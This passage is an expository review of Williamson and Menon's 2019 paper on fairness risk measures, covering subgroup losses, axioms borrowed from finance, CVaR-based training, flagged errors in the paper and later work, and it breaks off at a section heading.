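# "Fairness Risk Measures" by Robert C. Williamson and Aditya Menon (ICML 2019)

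## What problem does the paper address, and what does it count as fair?

*Fairness Risk Measures* (Williamson and Menon, ICML 2019) addresses the concern that a predictor used in decisions about people, such as a program that scores loan applicants, may work well for one group and badly for another. Williamson and Menon propose computing the predictor's average loss on each group separately, then training it to minimise a single number that combines those averages. They take the rules for combining them from mathematical finance, where analysts use risk measures to quantify how much an investment might lose.

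### What ordinary training leaves out

Supervised learning starts from examples with known answers. A bank might hold a file of past borrowers, with features x for each one (income, debts, years in work) and a label y (repaid or defaulted). A predictor f takes x and returns a guess at y. A loss function ℓ(y, f(x)) measures how bad the guess is. The simplest, zero-one loss, is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Training searches a family of candidate predictors for the one with the lowest expected loss, E[ℓ(Y, f(X))], which statisticians call the risk. Nobody knows the true distribution of future borrowers, so in practice training minimises the average loss over the examples in the file.

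A model's average error can be low even when its errors for one group are large. Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues (2022), in *Superquantiles at Work*, built a toy regression problem in which 80% of the data points follow one curve and 20% follow another. Ordinary least squares left the larger group with an average error of 4.59 and the smaller group with 17.76. The method was working as intended, because fitting the larger group well is the easiest way to lower the overall average. The survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) gives a commercial example, a model whose predictions are too high for male customers and too low for female ones.

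The sensitive feature, S, is the attribute that divides people into the groups being compared, such as gender, race or income. Deleting S from the data does not solve the problem, because other features usually contain much of the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these "redundant encodings". A fairness method therefore needs an explicit criterion, and by 2019 researchers had proposed several.

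### Three older criteria

Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable predictions in every group. For two groups and a yes-or-no prediction:

P(f(X) = 1 | S = 0) = P(f(X) = 1 | S = 1)

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls demographic parity "statistical parity" and requires the people who receive any given decision to have the same demographic make-up as the population they come from. This definition does not use the true label Y. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) notes that this is an advantage where the labels reflect past bias. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to leaving the label out. A lender could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another and still satisfy the definition. And if default rates really differ between the groups, demographic parity rules out even a predictor that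 is always right.

Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues offered instead, compares only people with the same true label:

P(f(X) = 1 | S = 0, Y = y) = P(f(X) = 1 | S = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Among loan applicants who would repay, the chance of approval must be the same for every group, and this must also hold among those who would default. A perfect predictor always meets both conditions.

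The third criterion, equal error rates, requires the predictor to be wrong equally often in each group:

P(f(X) ≠ Y | S = s) = P(f(X) ≠ Y | S = s′), for all groups s and s′

It comes from Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016). *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* calls a violation "disparate mistreatment" and also gives versions for particular kinds of error, such as false positives. To show how it can differ from demographic parity, Zafar and colleagues use six imaginary pedestrians, three men and three women, and classifiers that pick whom the police should stop for carrying a weapon. One classifier stops two of the three men and two of the three women, so it satisfies demographic parity. It makes no mistakes about the men but gets two of the three women wrong, stopping the one who is unarmed and letting one of the two armed women pass.

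### Two difficulties with the earlier methods

Williamson and Menon had two complaints about several of the methods researchers had built around such criteria.

Many methods handled only two groups. A common way to measure unfairness is to take the largest difference in predictions between any two groups. With two groups that is a single comparison, but the number of terms grows with the square of the number of groups, and for a sensitive feature such as income, which can take any value on a scale, the calculation becomes infeasible. (A simple variant, which the authors credit to Agarwal and colleagues, removes the squared growth.)

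Other methods coped with any kind of sensitive feature but led to non-convex training problems. A function g is convex if, for any two points a and b and any t between 0 and 1,

g((1 − t)a + tb) ≤ (1 − t)g(a) + t·g(b)

The graph of a convex function is shaped like a bowl, so a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it. Training algorithms adjust a predictor's parameters in small downhill steps. If the surface is convex, any low point where they settle is the lowest, but otherwise they can stop in a dip far above the best solution, and runs from different starting points can end with different predictors.

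Fairness conditions can easily make the problem non-convex. The gap between two groups is one loss minus another, and the difference between two convex functions need not be convex. Zafar and colleagues had a convex training loss, but their fairness conditions were generally non-convex, so they had to replace the conditions with a more tractable proxy. Other methods penalise the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive feature, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. These methods work for any number of groups and for continuous features, but the resulting objective is typically non-convex.

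One existing approach, which penalises the covariance between the prediction and the sensitive feature, is already general and convex. But according to Williamson and Menon, it measures fairness with a linear loss that differs from the loss used to measure accuracy. They wanted a convex method that uses the same loss for both. Convexity helps most with simple models such as linear ones, because training a neural network is a non-convex problem even without a fairness term.

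### From group losses to a definition of fairness

The construction begins with the subgroup risk, a predictor's average loss on one group:

L_s(f) = E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | S = s]

On a finite data set, this is the average loss of the examples in group s. Calculating it requires knowing each person's group. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* points out that law or company policy sometimes forbids developers to use that information.

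Now pick a person at random from the population and note the subgroup risk of that person's group. The result is a random variable, L(f), which takes the value L_s(f) with probability P(S = s). With four groups it has at most four values. Its mean weights each subgroup risk by the size of the group, and that weighted mean equals the average loss over everybody:

E[L(f)] = E[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

Ordinary training therefore already minimises the mean of the subgroup risks, regardless of their spread. Much of the paper relies on treating these risks as a random variable, because any existing tool for summarising an uncertain loss then becomes a candidate for summarising them.

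Williamson and Menon call a predictor f perfectly fair, with respect to the loss ℓ, if L(f) is constant, meaning that every group has the same average loss (Definition 1). With zero-one loss, this is the equal-error-rates criterion. Other losses give other criteria, and they advise choosing an ℓ that captures everything that matters about the problem apart from fairness. Suppose a lender's only errors are wrongly refusing 10% of applicants from one group and wrongly accepting 10% from another. Under zero-one loss the lender is perfectly fair, although only the first group has a grievance. The lender would fail equalised odds, but would fail Definition 1 only if the designer had chosen a loss that treats a wrongful refusal as worse than a wrongful approval.

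Definition 3 relaxes the requirement. Let D be a deviation measure, a number for how far a random variable is from being constant; the standard deviation is the familiar case. A predictor is ε-approximately fair if

D(L(f)) ≤ ε

(The January 2019 preprint has a strict inequality here, which makes no practical difference.) The definition applies to two groups, fifty groups, or a continuous feature such as income.

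To train for approximate fairness, Williamson and Menon add the deviation to the ordinary objective as a penalty and choose the predictor f that minimises

E(L(f)) + λ·D(L(f))

The positive number λ sets how much extra average loss the designer will accept for a given reduction in spread. The expression is an aggregator, a rule that combines the subgroup risks into one number. Setting λ to zero results in ordinary training.

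Williamson and Menon write that "Definition 1 is not new as a measure of perfect fairness." Michele Donini and colleagues had used essentially the same idea in 2018, restricted to people whose true label is positive, and several other papers of that period had relied on it implicitly. Williamson and Menon claim as their own the approximate notion in Definition 3, a training method based on conditional value at risk (roughly, the average loss of the worst-served groups), and the connection to financial risk measures, whose mathematics they took from earlier work. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* credits them with pioneering this use of risk measures.

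### A worked example

Take four groups of equal size and two predictors, A and B, with these subgroup risks:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.112 |
| Predictor B | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

Ordinary training selects A because its average risk is 0.25, compared with 0.28 for B, but only B is perfectly fair. With the standard deviation as D, the penalised objective is 0.25 + 0.112λ for A and 0.28 for B, so B has the lower objective once λ exceeds about 0.27. Switching from A to B reduces group 4's risk from 0.40 to 0.28 and group 3's slightly, but nearly triples group 1's.

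For two groups, "Fairness Risk Measures" gives the standard deviation of the subgroup risks as half the gap between them, ½·|L_0 − L_1|, without mentioning that this holds only when the groups are equally large. If one group makes up a share p of the population, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) times the gap. This multiplier is 0.5 at p = 0.5, 0.3 at p = 0.1, and about 0.1 at p = 0.01. A gap of 0.20 between a majority and a 1% minority thus produces a standard deviation of about 0.02, while the paper's formula gives 0.10. The formula therefore overstates how strongly the objective protects small groups. The paper allows a designer to replace the true group shares with chosen weights, and equal weights bring the multiplier back to 0.5.

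### Why not demand exact equality?

B has equal subgroup risks, so it is perfectly fair, unlike A. Williamson and Menon argue against requiring perfect fairness when searching for the best predictor, because no method that learns from a finite sample can guarantee it on new people. If B's true error rate were 28% in every group and an auditor tested it on 100 people from each, the measured rates would typically differ from 28% by four or five percentage points through chance alone.

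A model can also have equal subgroup risks and still predict badly. Laguel and colleagues observe that a model with identical group losses "could be no better than random guessing in the worst case". A coin toss is wrong half the time for every applicant, so under zero-one loss its subgroup risk is 0.50 in all four groups, and it satisfies Definition 1 as fully as B does. Hardt and colleagues note the same weakness in equalised odds, which a lender can satisfy by refusing everyone. The objective includes the mean to exclude such solutions. B scores 0.28 and the coin toss 0.50, whatever the value of λ.

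However, the mean does not always suffice. All four groups are better off under A than under the coin toss, yet with the standard deviation as D and λ above about 2.24, the objective ranks the coin toss ahead. Definition 3 leaves the choice of D open, and for some choices of D and λ, the objective ranks a predictor above one that is better for everybody, which the paper's axioms for aggregators forbid.

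## Which ways of combining group losses qualify, and what comes from finance?

Williamson and Menon call an aggregator a fairness risk measure if it satisfies seven axioms, most of them from finance. The axioms are meant to exclude aggregators that can rank a coin toss above a predictor that is better for every group.

### Risk measures in finance

A bank does not know what its portfolio will lose next month, so it can model the loss as a random variable Z. A risk measure R maps Z to a single number, R(Z), which the bank can interpret as the capital to hold in reserve. For many years the industry standard was value at risk, a quantile of the loss. The 95% value at risk is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most 5%.

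Value at risk can make diversification appear to increase risk. If two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing $100, each alone has a 95% value at risk of zero. But the chance that at least one defaults is 7.84%, so the pair has a value at risk of $100. A bank could reduce the measured risk to zero by booking the loans in separate units and adding the two figures.

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) examined quantile methods of this kind and the rules that exchanges and US securities regulators used. They proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all four. Three of them (monotonicity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity) appear under the same names in the table below. The fourth is subadditivity, R(Z + Z′) ≤ R(Z) + R(Z′), which value at risk lacks. In 2016 the Basel Committee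 on Banking Supervision replaced value at risk in its market-risk rules with expected shortfall, another name for conditional value at risk (CVaR).

### The seven axioms

Williamson and Menon move from finance to fairness by treating the groups as the possible outcomes. Z and Z′ now stand for two patterns of subgroup risks, and C for a constant.

| Axiom | Formula | Williamson and Menon's reason |
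|---|---|---|
| F1 Convexity | R((1 − t)Z + tZ′) ≤ (1 − t)R(Z) + tR(Z′) for 0 < t < 1 | Splitting the population should not lower the measured risk |
| F2 Positive homogeneity | R(0) = 0, and R(cZ) = cR(Z) for c > 0 | Rescaling the loss should not change which predictor is best |
| F3 Monotonicity | R(Z) ≤ R(Z′) if Z ≤ Z′ almost surely | If every subgroup risk falls, the overall risk should not rise |
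| F4 Lower semicontinuity | {Z : R(Z) ≤ C} is closed | A technical condition that avoids problems with limits |
| F5 Translation invariance | R(Z + C) = R(Z) + C | Adding a constant to every loss does not change the unfairness |
| F6 Aversity | R(Z) > E(Z) for any non-constant Z | Departures from perfect fairness should carry a penalty |
| F7 Law invariance | R(Z) = R(Z′) if Z and Z′ have the same distribution | It should not matter which group bears which risk |

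F6 excludes ordinary training, which combines group losses by taking their mean. F7 limits a designer who thinks one group's losses matter more than another's, perhaps because of past discrimination. When groups are the same size, shuffling the risks among them must leave R unchanged, so the designer has to express that view by changing the group weights. F4 matters only when there are infinitely many groups, because with finitely many the other axioms already make R continuous.

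In the appendix to the January 2019 preprint, Williamson and Menon write that only F2 can be relaxed without causing problems, and call it "desirable but not essential". Finance has a wider class, the convex risk measures, that doesn't require F2. One example, the entropic risk measure R(Z) = log E[exp(Z)], satisfies the other six axioms but not F2. For two equal groups with risks 0.1 and 0.3, it exceeds the mean by 2.5%. If the designer records the same losses in units a tenth the size, the risks become 1 and 3, and the measure exceeds the mean by 22%. A change of units can therefore change which predictor wins. Williamson and Menon suggest optimised certainty equivalents for future work. This family includes the entropic measure, so part of it falls outside the paper's definition.

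### Two uses of convexity

The main argument for F1 concerns splitting. Suppose S divides the population into two groups. Write the subgroup risks as a sum, L = L⁰ + L¹, where L⁰ keeps the risk of group 0 and has a zero for group 1, and L¹ does the reverse. (The paper also multiplies each piece by its group's share of the population, but then the pieces no longer add up to L.) Given F2, convexity is equivalent to subadditivity. Without it there can be cases where

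R(L) > R(L⁰) + R(L¹)

and an organisation could lower its measured risk by assessing the groups separately and adding the results.

This can happen when the aggregator is a quantile, such as the second-highest subgroup risk. Predictor A from the earlier table has subgroup risks of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, so its score is 0.30. When each group is assessed on its own, with the other three risks set to zero, the second-highest value is always zero, so the four scores add up to zero.

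However, convexity does not prevent harm from being hidden when groups are merged within a single assessment. For example, merging groups 3 and 4 of predictor A gives one group with a risk of 0.35, which lowers the largest subgroup risk from 0.40 to 0.35.

Williamson and Menon call the other use of convexity a "side benefit", although it answers their complaint about earlier training methods. Take two predictors f and g, and suppose the loss is convex, so that in every group s

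L_s((1 − t)f + tg) ≤ (1 − t)L_s(f) + tL_s(g)

Applying R to both sides gives

R(L((1 − t)f + tg)) ≤ R((1 − t)L(f) + tL(g)) ≤ (1 − t)R(L(f)) + tR(L(g))

The first inequality holds because R is monotone and the second because R is convex, so convexity of R alone would not be enough. With both properties, the whole objective is convex in the predictor, provided that any mixture of two candidate predictors is also a candidate.

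### How close is the link to finance?

Williamson and Menon define a coherent measure of risk as one that satisfies F1 to F5. These are the four properties of Artzner and colleagues, with convexity in place of subadditivity, plus F4. A fairness risk measure satisfies F1 to F7, so it is coherent.

Corollary 12 adds that a fairness risk measure is also a regular measure of risk, a class that Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced. Regularity requires F1, F4, F6 and R(C) = C for any constant C. The paper derives the last condition from F5 and F6, but the derivation needs F2, which supplies R(0) = 0. Rockafellar (2010), in *Risk Versus Deviation, Regret and Entropic Duality*, takes R(C) = C as an axiom of coherence in place of F5. With subadditivity, the two versions are equivalent, since R(C) = C then gives R(Z + C) ≤ R(Z) + C and R(Z) ≤ R(Z + C) − C, which together imply F5.

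Williamson and Menon say that risk measures inspired their axioms, so the corollary does not show that fairness and finance independently arrived at the same rules. It does let them use existing results about risk measures, two of which explain a good deal about how the aggregators behave.

### The worst case over reweightings

The first result is that every coherent measure is a worst-case average. Artzner and colleagues put this in terms of scenarios. For a finite number of groups it reads

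R(L(f)) = max over q in U of Σ_s q_s·L_s(f)

where each q is a list of group weights and U is a set of such lists. F1 and F2 make R a maximum of weighted sums. F3 keeps the weights from being negative, and F5 makes them add up to 1. F6 requires the true group shares to lie in the interior of U, so that some permitted list always gives more weight to the worse-served groups.

The choice of U determines how cautious the measure is. If U contains only the true shares, R is the mean, which for predictor A is 0.25. If U contains every possible list of weights, all the weight can go to the worst-served group, and R is the maximum, 0.40. If no group may have a weight above one half, the worst case puts half the weight on group 3 and half on group 4, and R is 0.35. This last case is an example of CVaR, the paper's main fairness risk measure.

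A predictor with a low R therefore has a low average loss under every population mix in U, including those that differ from the training data. Fröhlich and Williamson (2022), in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, connect this to the distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and ambiguity, where they are not. They use the term "hallucinated ambiguity" for cases where a decision maker has one distribution but deliberately considers a whole set. A designer who minimises a fairness risk measure treats the group shares this way.

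### Mean plus deviation, and when it is monotone

The other result connects the axioms to the penalised objective. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2011), in *The Fundamental Risk Quadrangle in Risk Management, Optimization and Statistical Estimation*, set out a scheme that links measures of risk to measures of deviation. Williamson and Menon quote the relevant part as Theorem 14 (Theorem 13 in the preprint):

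R(Z) = E(Z) + D(Z) and D(Z) = R(Z) − E(Z)

These equations pair each regular measure of risk with exactly one regular measure of deviation. A deviation measure D is regular if it is convex, lower semicontinuous, zero for constants and positive for everything else. The full scheme also includes regret and error. *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization* (Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues, 2026) revisits and extends the scheme.

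R is positively homogeneous exactly when D is. It is monotone exactly when

D(Z) ≤ sup Z − E(Z) for all Z

where sup Z is the largest subgroup risk. To see why the condition is necessary, compare Z with the pattern in which every group has the risk sup Z. A monotone R cannot score Z higher than that constant, so R(Z) ≤ sup Z, and subtracting E(Z) gives the condition. Conversely, suppose the condition holds and R is subadditive. If Z ≤ Z′, then R(Z) ≤ R(Z′) + R(Z − Z′) ≤ R(Z′) + sup(Z − Z′) ≤ R(Z′), because Z − Z′ is never positive.

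Williamson and Menon write that this construction lets them build a fairness risk measure from a regular measure of deviation, but it guarantees only a regular measure of risk. The designer must still check positive homogeneity, law invariance and the bound above. The bound also limits λ. Multiplying D by λ gives a new deviation measure, as they observe, but the new measure may violate the bound. The maximum, for instance, corresponds to D(Z) = sup Z − E(Z), which meets the bound with equality, so any λ above 1 breaks monotonicity.

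### Remark 9 and levelling down

Remark 9 in both versions of the paper mistakenly states that the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation "does not satisfy F1", the convexity axiom. The standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations, and it scales with its argument, so it is convex. Adding the mean keeps it convex. F3 is the axiom that can fail.

With two equal groups and λ = 2, subgroup risks of 0.1 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives a score of 0.40. Risks of 0.3 and 0.3 score 0.30. Minimising the score therefore favours the second pattern, although it leaves one group worse off and neither better off. Reducing a gap in this way is called levelling down. For two equal groups, the score equals (1 + λ)/2 times the higher risk plus (1 − λ)/2 times the lower one. At λ = 2 the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, so extra losses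 for the better-served group lower the score.

The same failure can make training non-convex. Suppose a model has one parameter w, and the two groups' losses are w² and 1, both convex in w. With λ = 2 the objective is

(w² + 1)/2 + |w² − 1|

It has two minima, at w = −1 and w = 1, where it equals 1, and it rises to 1.5 between them at w = 0. One group has no loss at w = 0. At either minimum, that group's loss is 1, and the other group's loss is no lower than at w = 0.

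Whether F3 fails depends on λ and on the size of the smallest group. If that group makes up a share p of the population, the monotonicity condition holds exactly when

λ ≤ √(p/(1 − p))

The limit on λ is 1 for two equal groups, about 0.58 for four equal groups, and about 0.10 when the smallest group is 1% of the population. If the sensitive feature has a continuous distribution, no positive λ qualifies. Up to the limit, mean plus standard deviation satisfies all seven axioms. With two equal groups and λ = 1, it equals the larger of the two risks, which is the worst-group objective that CVaR approaches as α nears 1. Remark 9 therefore excludes some aggregators that belong in the class, and gives the wrong reason for excluding the others.

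F3 stops an aggregator from preferring a levelled-down predictor, but it allows a tie. The maximum, for instance, gives 0.30 to both patterns in the example. F3 also constrains R, not D, so it protects only a designer who minimises R itself. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) notes that optimisation models commonly put a fairness measure either in the objective or in a constraint. If a designer uses Definition 3 as a constraint, D(L(f)) ≤ ε, with a small enough ε, risks of 0.3 and 0.3 satisfy it but risks of 0.1 and 0.3 do not, whichever regular deviation measure D is.

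### The link to inequality measures

Long before *Fairness Risk Measures*, the economist Atkinson treated measuring income inequality as formally equivalent to measuring the risk of a gamble (*On the measurement of inequality*, 1970). For distributions with the same mean, he linked agreement among different welfare judgements to the principle of transfers, under which moving income from a richer person to a poorer one raises social welfare.

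Fairness risk measures follow a version of this principle for losses. Suppose two groups of equal size have risks 0.1 and 0.3. F7 implies that swapping the risks leaves the score unchanged. Risks of 0.2 and 0.2 are halfway between the original and swapped risks, so F1 implies that their score cannot be higher, and F6 implies that it is strictly lower.

Till Speicher and colleagues in 2018, and Hoda Heidari and colleagues in 2019, had proposed fairness axioms modelled on inequality measures. Williamson and Menon discuss how inequality measures relate to risk measures in Remark 13, which they added for the ICML version. One can derive either kind of measure from the other, and many, but not all, of the desirable properties carry over in each direction. A designer who starts from a familiar inequality index therefore cannot assume that the resulting aggregator satisfies F1 to F7.

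### Choosing within the class

Many aggregators satisfy the axioms. Williamson later studied the class in more depth with Christian Fröhlich, concentrating on spectral risk measures, which the 2019 paper had named as a subject for future work. A spectral measure sorts the outcomes from worst to best and takes a weighted average, giving worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, predictor A scores 0.30. Predictor B, whose risk is 0.28 in every group, scores 0.28. Because every group has a positive weight, this measure also breaks the tie that the maximum leaves, and any levelling down raises the score.

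Fröhlich and Williamson give a new derivation of Kusuoka's theorem, which represents the coherent measures they study in terms of spectral ones. They describe the spectral family as a systematic way to move between indifference to risk and extreme caution. They also conclude that no objective rule for combining two risk measures could spare the designer from choosing a measure, because the set of legitimate combination rules is essentially as rich as the set of risk measures.

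## How is a classifier trained this way, and what did the experiments show?

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the main fairness risk measure in Williamson and Menon's paper, is the average of the worst share 1 − α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(Z) = E(Z | Z > q_α(Z))

Here q_α(Z) is the quantile at level α. With subgroup risks, α = 0.75 means averaging over the worst-served quarter of the population. For the earlier predictors A and B, with four equal groups, this gives:

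| α | Groups averaged | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 3, 4 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

B becomes preferable above α = 1/6, where A's CVaR passes 0.28. At that value, the worst share includes only part of group 1. The same is true at α = 0.1, where the worst 90% consists of groups 2, 3 and 4 and three-fifths of group 1, and A's CVaR is 0.267. The formula above would leave out group 1 entirely and give 0.30. Williamson and Menon say in a footnote that they gloss over this complication, and refer readers to Rockafellar and Uryasev.

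CVaR takes the worst case over reweightings of the groups, where each group's weight can be at most 1/(1 − α) times its share of the population. A group that makes up 1% of the population can therefore receive at most 10% of the weight when α = 0.9, and can receive all of it only when α is at least 0.99.

The two extremes of α correspond to rival principles of justice. As α approaches 1, CVaR becomes the largest subgroup risk, which Williamson and Menon link to John Rawls's maximin principle of judging an arrangement by its worst-off position. As α approaches 0, CVaR becomes the mean, which they link to John Harsanyi's impartial observer, who does not know what position in society they will have. They make the link to Harsanyi only for equally weighted groups, although an observer with an equal chance of being any individual would weight groups by size. They also cite a 2005 study by Traub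 and colleagues of people's attitudes to utility and fairness, which found that something between the two principles fitted the answers best.

### The training objective

CVaR looks awkward to minimise, because the groups that belong to the worst share change as the predictor changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev had published a way around this in 2000. Their formula replaces the quantile with a free threshold ρ:

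CVaR_α(Z) = min over ρ of { ρ + E[Z − ρ]₊ / (1 − α) }

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Raising ρ slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by P(Z > ρ)/(1 − α) times that amount. The two effects balance when P(Z > ρ) = 1 − α, so the best ρ is the quantile. For predictor A at α = 0.5, setting ρ = 0.2 leaves excesses of 0.1 and 0.2 for groups 3 and 4. The mean excess over all four groups is 0.075, and 0.2 + 0.075/0.5 = 0.35, as in the table.

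To train a classifier, Williamson and Menon put the subgroup risks in place of Z and minimise over the predictor and the threshold together. With n groups and m_s training examples in group s, the objective (Equation 27) is

min over f and ρ of { ρ + 1/(n(1 − α)) · Σ_s [ (1/m_s)·Σ_{j in group s} ℓ(y_j, f(x_j)) − ρ ]₊ }

This is convex in f and ρ jointly whenever each group's average loss is convex in f. Any suitable convex solver can therefore handle it. With subgradient descent, one training step would be:

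1. Compute each group's average loss under the current predictor.
2. Set aside the groups whose average is below ρ.
3. Adjust the predictor to reduce the average losses of the remaining groups, with the same weight on each group.
4. Raise ρ if more than n(1 − α) groups are above it, and lower it if fewer are.

Step 3 weights the groups equally, whereas the population version of the objective weights them by size. The paper does not comment on this change. Equal weighting helps small groups, since a 1% minority counts as much as the majority, but it also makes training depend more on averages computed from few examples. At α = 0, the objective is the plain average of the group losses, which differs from the ordinary training objective unless the groups are equally large.

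A developer has to average each group's losses before comparing the result with ρ. Estimating these averages from small random batches adds noise, which raises the expected value of [average − ρ]₊, most of all for groups with few examples in the batch.

A continuous sensitive feature causes a different difficulty. If everyone in the sample has a different income, each person is a group of one, and the objective becomes

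min over f and ρ of { ρ + 1/(m(1 − α)) · Σ_j [ ℓ(y_j, f(x_j)) − ρ ]₊ }

where m is the number of examples. Income no longer appears anywhere in this expression. The objective would be the same for age, or for a random number. It concentrates on the people the model predicts worst, whoever they are. Williamson and Menon mention that one could instead estimate the feature's distribution from the sample, but to compare people by income a developer would also have to pool those with similar incomes when estimating the subgroup risks.

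### A slip in the printed formula

For equally weighted groups, the paper also describes CVaR as the average of the k largest subgroup risks, with k = nα (Equations 23 and 24; the preprint rounds nα up). Under the paper's definition of CVaR, k should be n(1 − α). For predictor A at α = 0.25, the printed formula gives the largest risk, 0.40, but the correct value is the average of the three largest, 0.30. At α = 0.75, the printed formula gives 0.30 and the correct value is 0.40. The printed formula therefore makes the measure less cautious as α rises, which contradicts the limits in the same section.

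If n(1 − α) is not a whole number, k is that number rounded down. The top k risks then share a total weight of k/(n(1 − α)), and the next-largest risk gets the rest. The training objective does not use k, so the slip does not affect it.

### Two older methods as special cases

In 2017 Yanbo Fan and colleagues proposed training a classifier to minimise the average of its k largest losses on individual examples. Their goal was robustness, not fairness between groups. Williamson and Menon point out that this average top-k loss is CVaR with every example as its own group. (They repeat the index slip here, printing α = k/m for m examples instead of 1 − k/m.) Fan and colleagues did not explicitly note this connection, although they used the same threshold formula, which Ogryczak and Tamir had derived in another context in 2003.

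The other case is the ν-SVM, a variant of the support vector machine (SVM) that Williamson had himself helped to invent in 2000. An SVM is a classifier that tries to keep examples well clear of the boundary between the two classes. With labels y of +1 and −1, the quantity −y·f(x) is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. Later researchers showed that the ν-SVM minimises

½‖f‖² + ν·CVaR_{1−ν}(−y·f(x))

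The first term penalises complicated predictors. The second averages over the fraction ν of examples that are classified worst, so with ν = 0.2 and 1,000 examples, it averages over 200 of them. The paper's index is correct here.

Neither method needs to know which group anyone belongs to, but they don't specifically protect groups. A single mislabelled example can have one of the largest individual losses, even though it would barely change the average loss in a group of a thousand.

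### The 2019 experiments

Williamson and Menon call their experiments an "empirical illustration". They used two data sets, each with a binary sensitive feature. The first is a synthetic set with two input features, taken from Donini and colleagues. The second is UCI Adult, a standard set of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the sensitive feature. They trained linear models with the squared hinge loss, [1 − y·f(x)]₊², which is zero for confidently correct predictions and grows quadratically otherwise.

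Williamson and Menon trained classifiers with α from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and repeated this over 100 random splits into 80% training and 20% test data. For each model they measured the average of the two subgroup risks and the absolute difference between them. The paper plots the results but gives no table of numbers. As α increased, the difference between the groups shrank and the average loss rose.

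On a single split, Williamson and Menon also compared the method with a standard SVM and with fair-ERM, Donini and colleagues' method for training under a fairness constraint. They concluded that for suitable α, CVaR "achieves relatively favourable tradeoffs". They acknowledge that they plotted the training loss, when a user might care about actual mistakes, and that they did not look separately at people whose true label is positive, as fair-ERM is designed to do. Both choices favour CVaR, because it was the method trained on the plotted quantity.

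The preprint's main plots use measures closer to fair-ERM's purpose. For accuracy, they use balanced error, the average of the error rates on positive and negative examples. For fairness, they use the gap between the two groups' true positive rates, which measures violation of equality of opportunity (equalised odds for y = 1 only).

Williamson and Menon again found that raising α reduced both unfairness and accuracy, and they described CVaR as generally "competitive" with fair-ERM. This is the more informative comparison, although it also uses a single split.

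With only two groups, however, the experiments could test very little of the framework. Let M be the average of the two group losses and G the gap between them. For α up to 0.5, the worst share contains all of the worse-served group and part of the other, and Equation 27 reduces to

M + α/(2(1 − α))·G

The multiplier on the gap is 0.056 at α = 0.1, 0.125 at 0.2, 0.214 at 0.3, 0.333 at 0.4 and 0.5 at 0.5. For every α from 0.5 up, the expression equals the larger of the two losses, which is the worst-group objective. The nine settings therefore give only five distinct objectives, and any difference in the plots between the settings from 0.5 to 0.9 must come from something other than the objective, such as the tuning of the models.

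The same formula equals the mean plus α/(1 − α) standard deviations, so in this range CVaR is identical to the aggregator rejected in Remark 9. The two could differ only with three or more groups.

The preprint includes one experiment with a continuous feature, "fnlwgt", a number in the Adult data that estimates how representative each person is. Williamson and Menon put essentially every person in a separate group and found that scores were more alike at α = 0.9 than at α = 0.1. But the sensitive feature drops out of the objective when each person is a separate group, so the result is not evidence about fairness with respect to fnlwgt.

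### Later work on training and guarantees

Equation 27 has kinks where a group's average loss crosses ρ, and these can slow the gradient methods common in machine learning. In their 2022 review, Laguel and colleagues show how to replace CVaR with a smooth approximation and compute its gradient.

Other researchers have bounded how far the CVaR measured on training data can be from its true value. In 2020, Lee and colleagues proved a bound for optimised certainty equivalents, the family that includes CVaR and the entropic measure. Their bound depends on the Rademacher complexity of the set of predictors, which measures how well those predictors can fit random noise. In the same year, Mhammedi and colleagues proved a bound specifically for CVaR. Its main error terms depend on (1 − α)m, in this report's notation, where m is the number of examples, so estimating CVaR at α = 0.9 from 10,000 examples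 is roughly as hard as estimating a mean from 1,000.

Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, point out that these earlier bounds treat every example as its own group. Theirs allow real groups with many members. They consider the worst case over reweightings ρ of the groups (here ρ is a list of weights, and π is a reference list such as the true shares) that satisfy two conditions:

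- No group's weight exceeds a fixed multiple of its reference weight, as in CVaR.
- The f-divergence between ρ and π, a measure of how different the two lists are overall, is at most β.

As β grows without limit, the second condition drops away and the measure becomes CVaR. A smaller β rules out the most extreme reweightings.

PAC-Bayesian bounds start from a probability distribution over predictors, chosen before seeing the data. The guarantee weakens as training moves further from that distribution. Because the bound is computable, Atbir and colleagues can train by minimising it, so the algorithm returns both a predictor and a guarantee on its subgroup-level risk. They give a separate result for groups with a single member, where their main bound becomes vacuous. Their measure is a worst-case average of subgroup risks, like a fairness risk measure, but they do not mention Williamson and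 Menon in their discussion of related work.

### Dentcheva and Tian's multi-class methods

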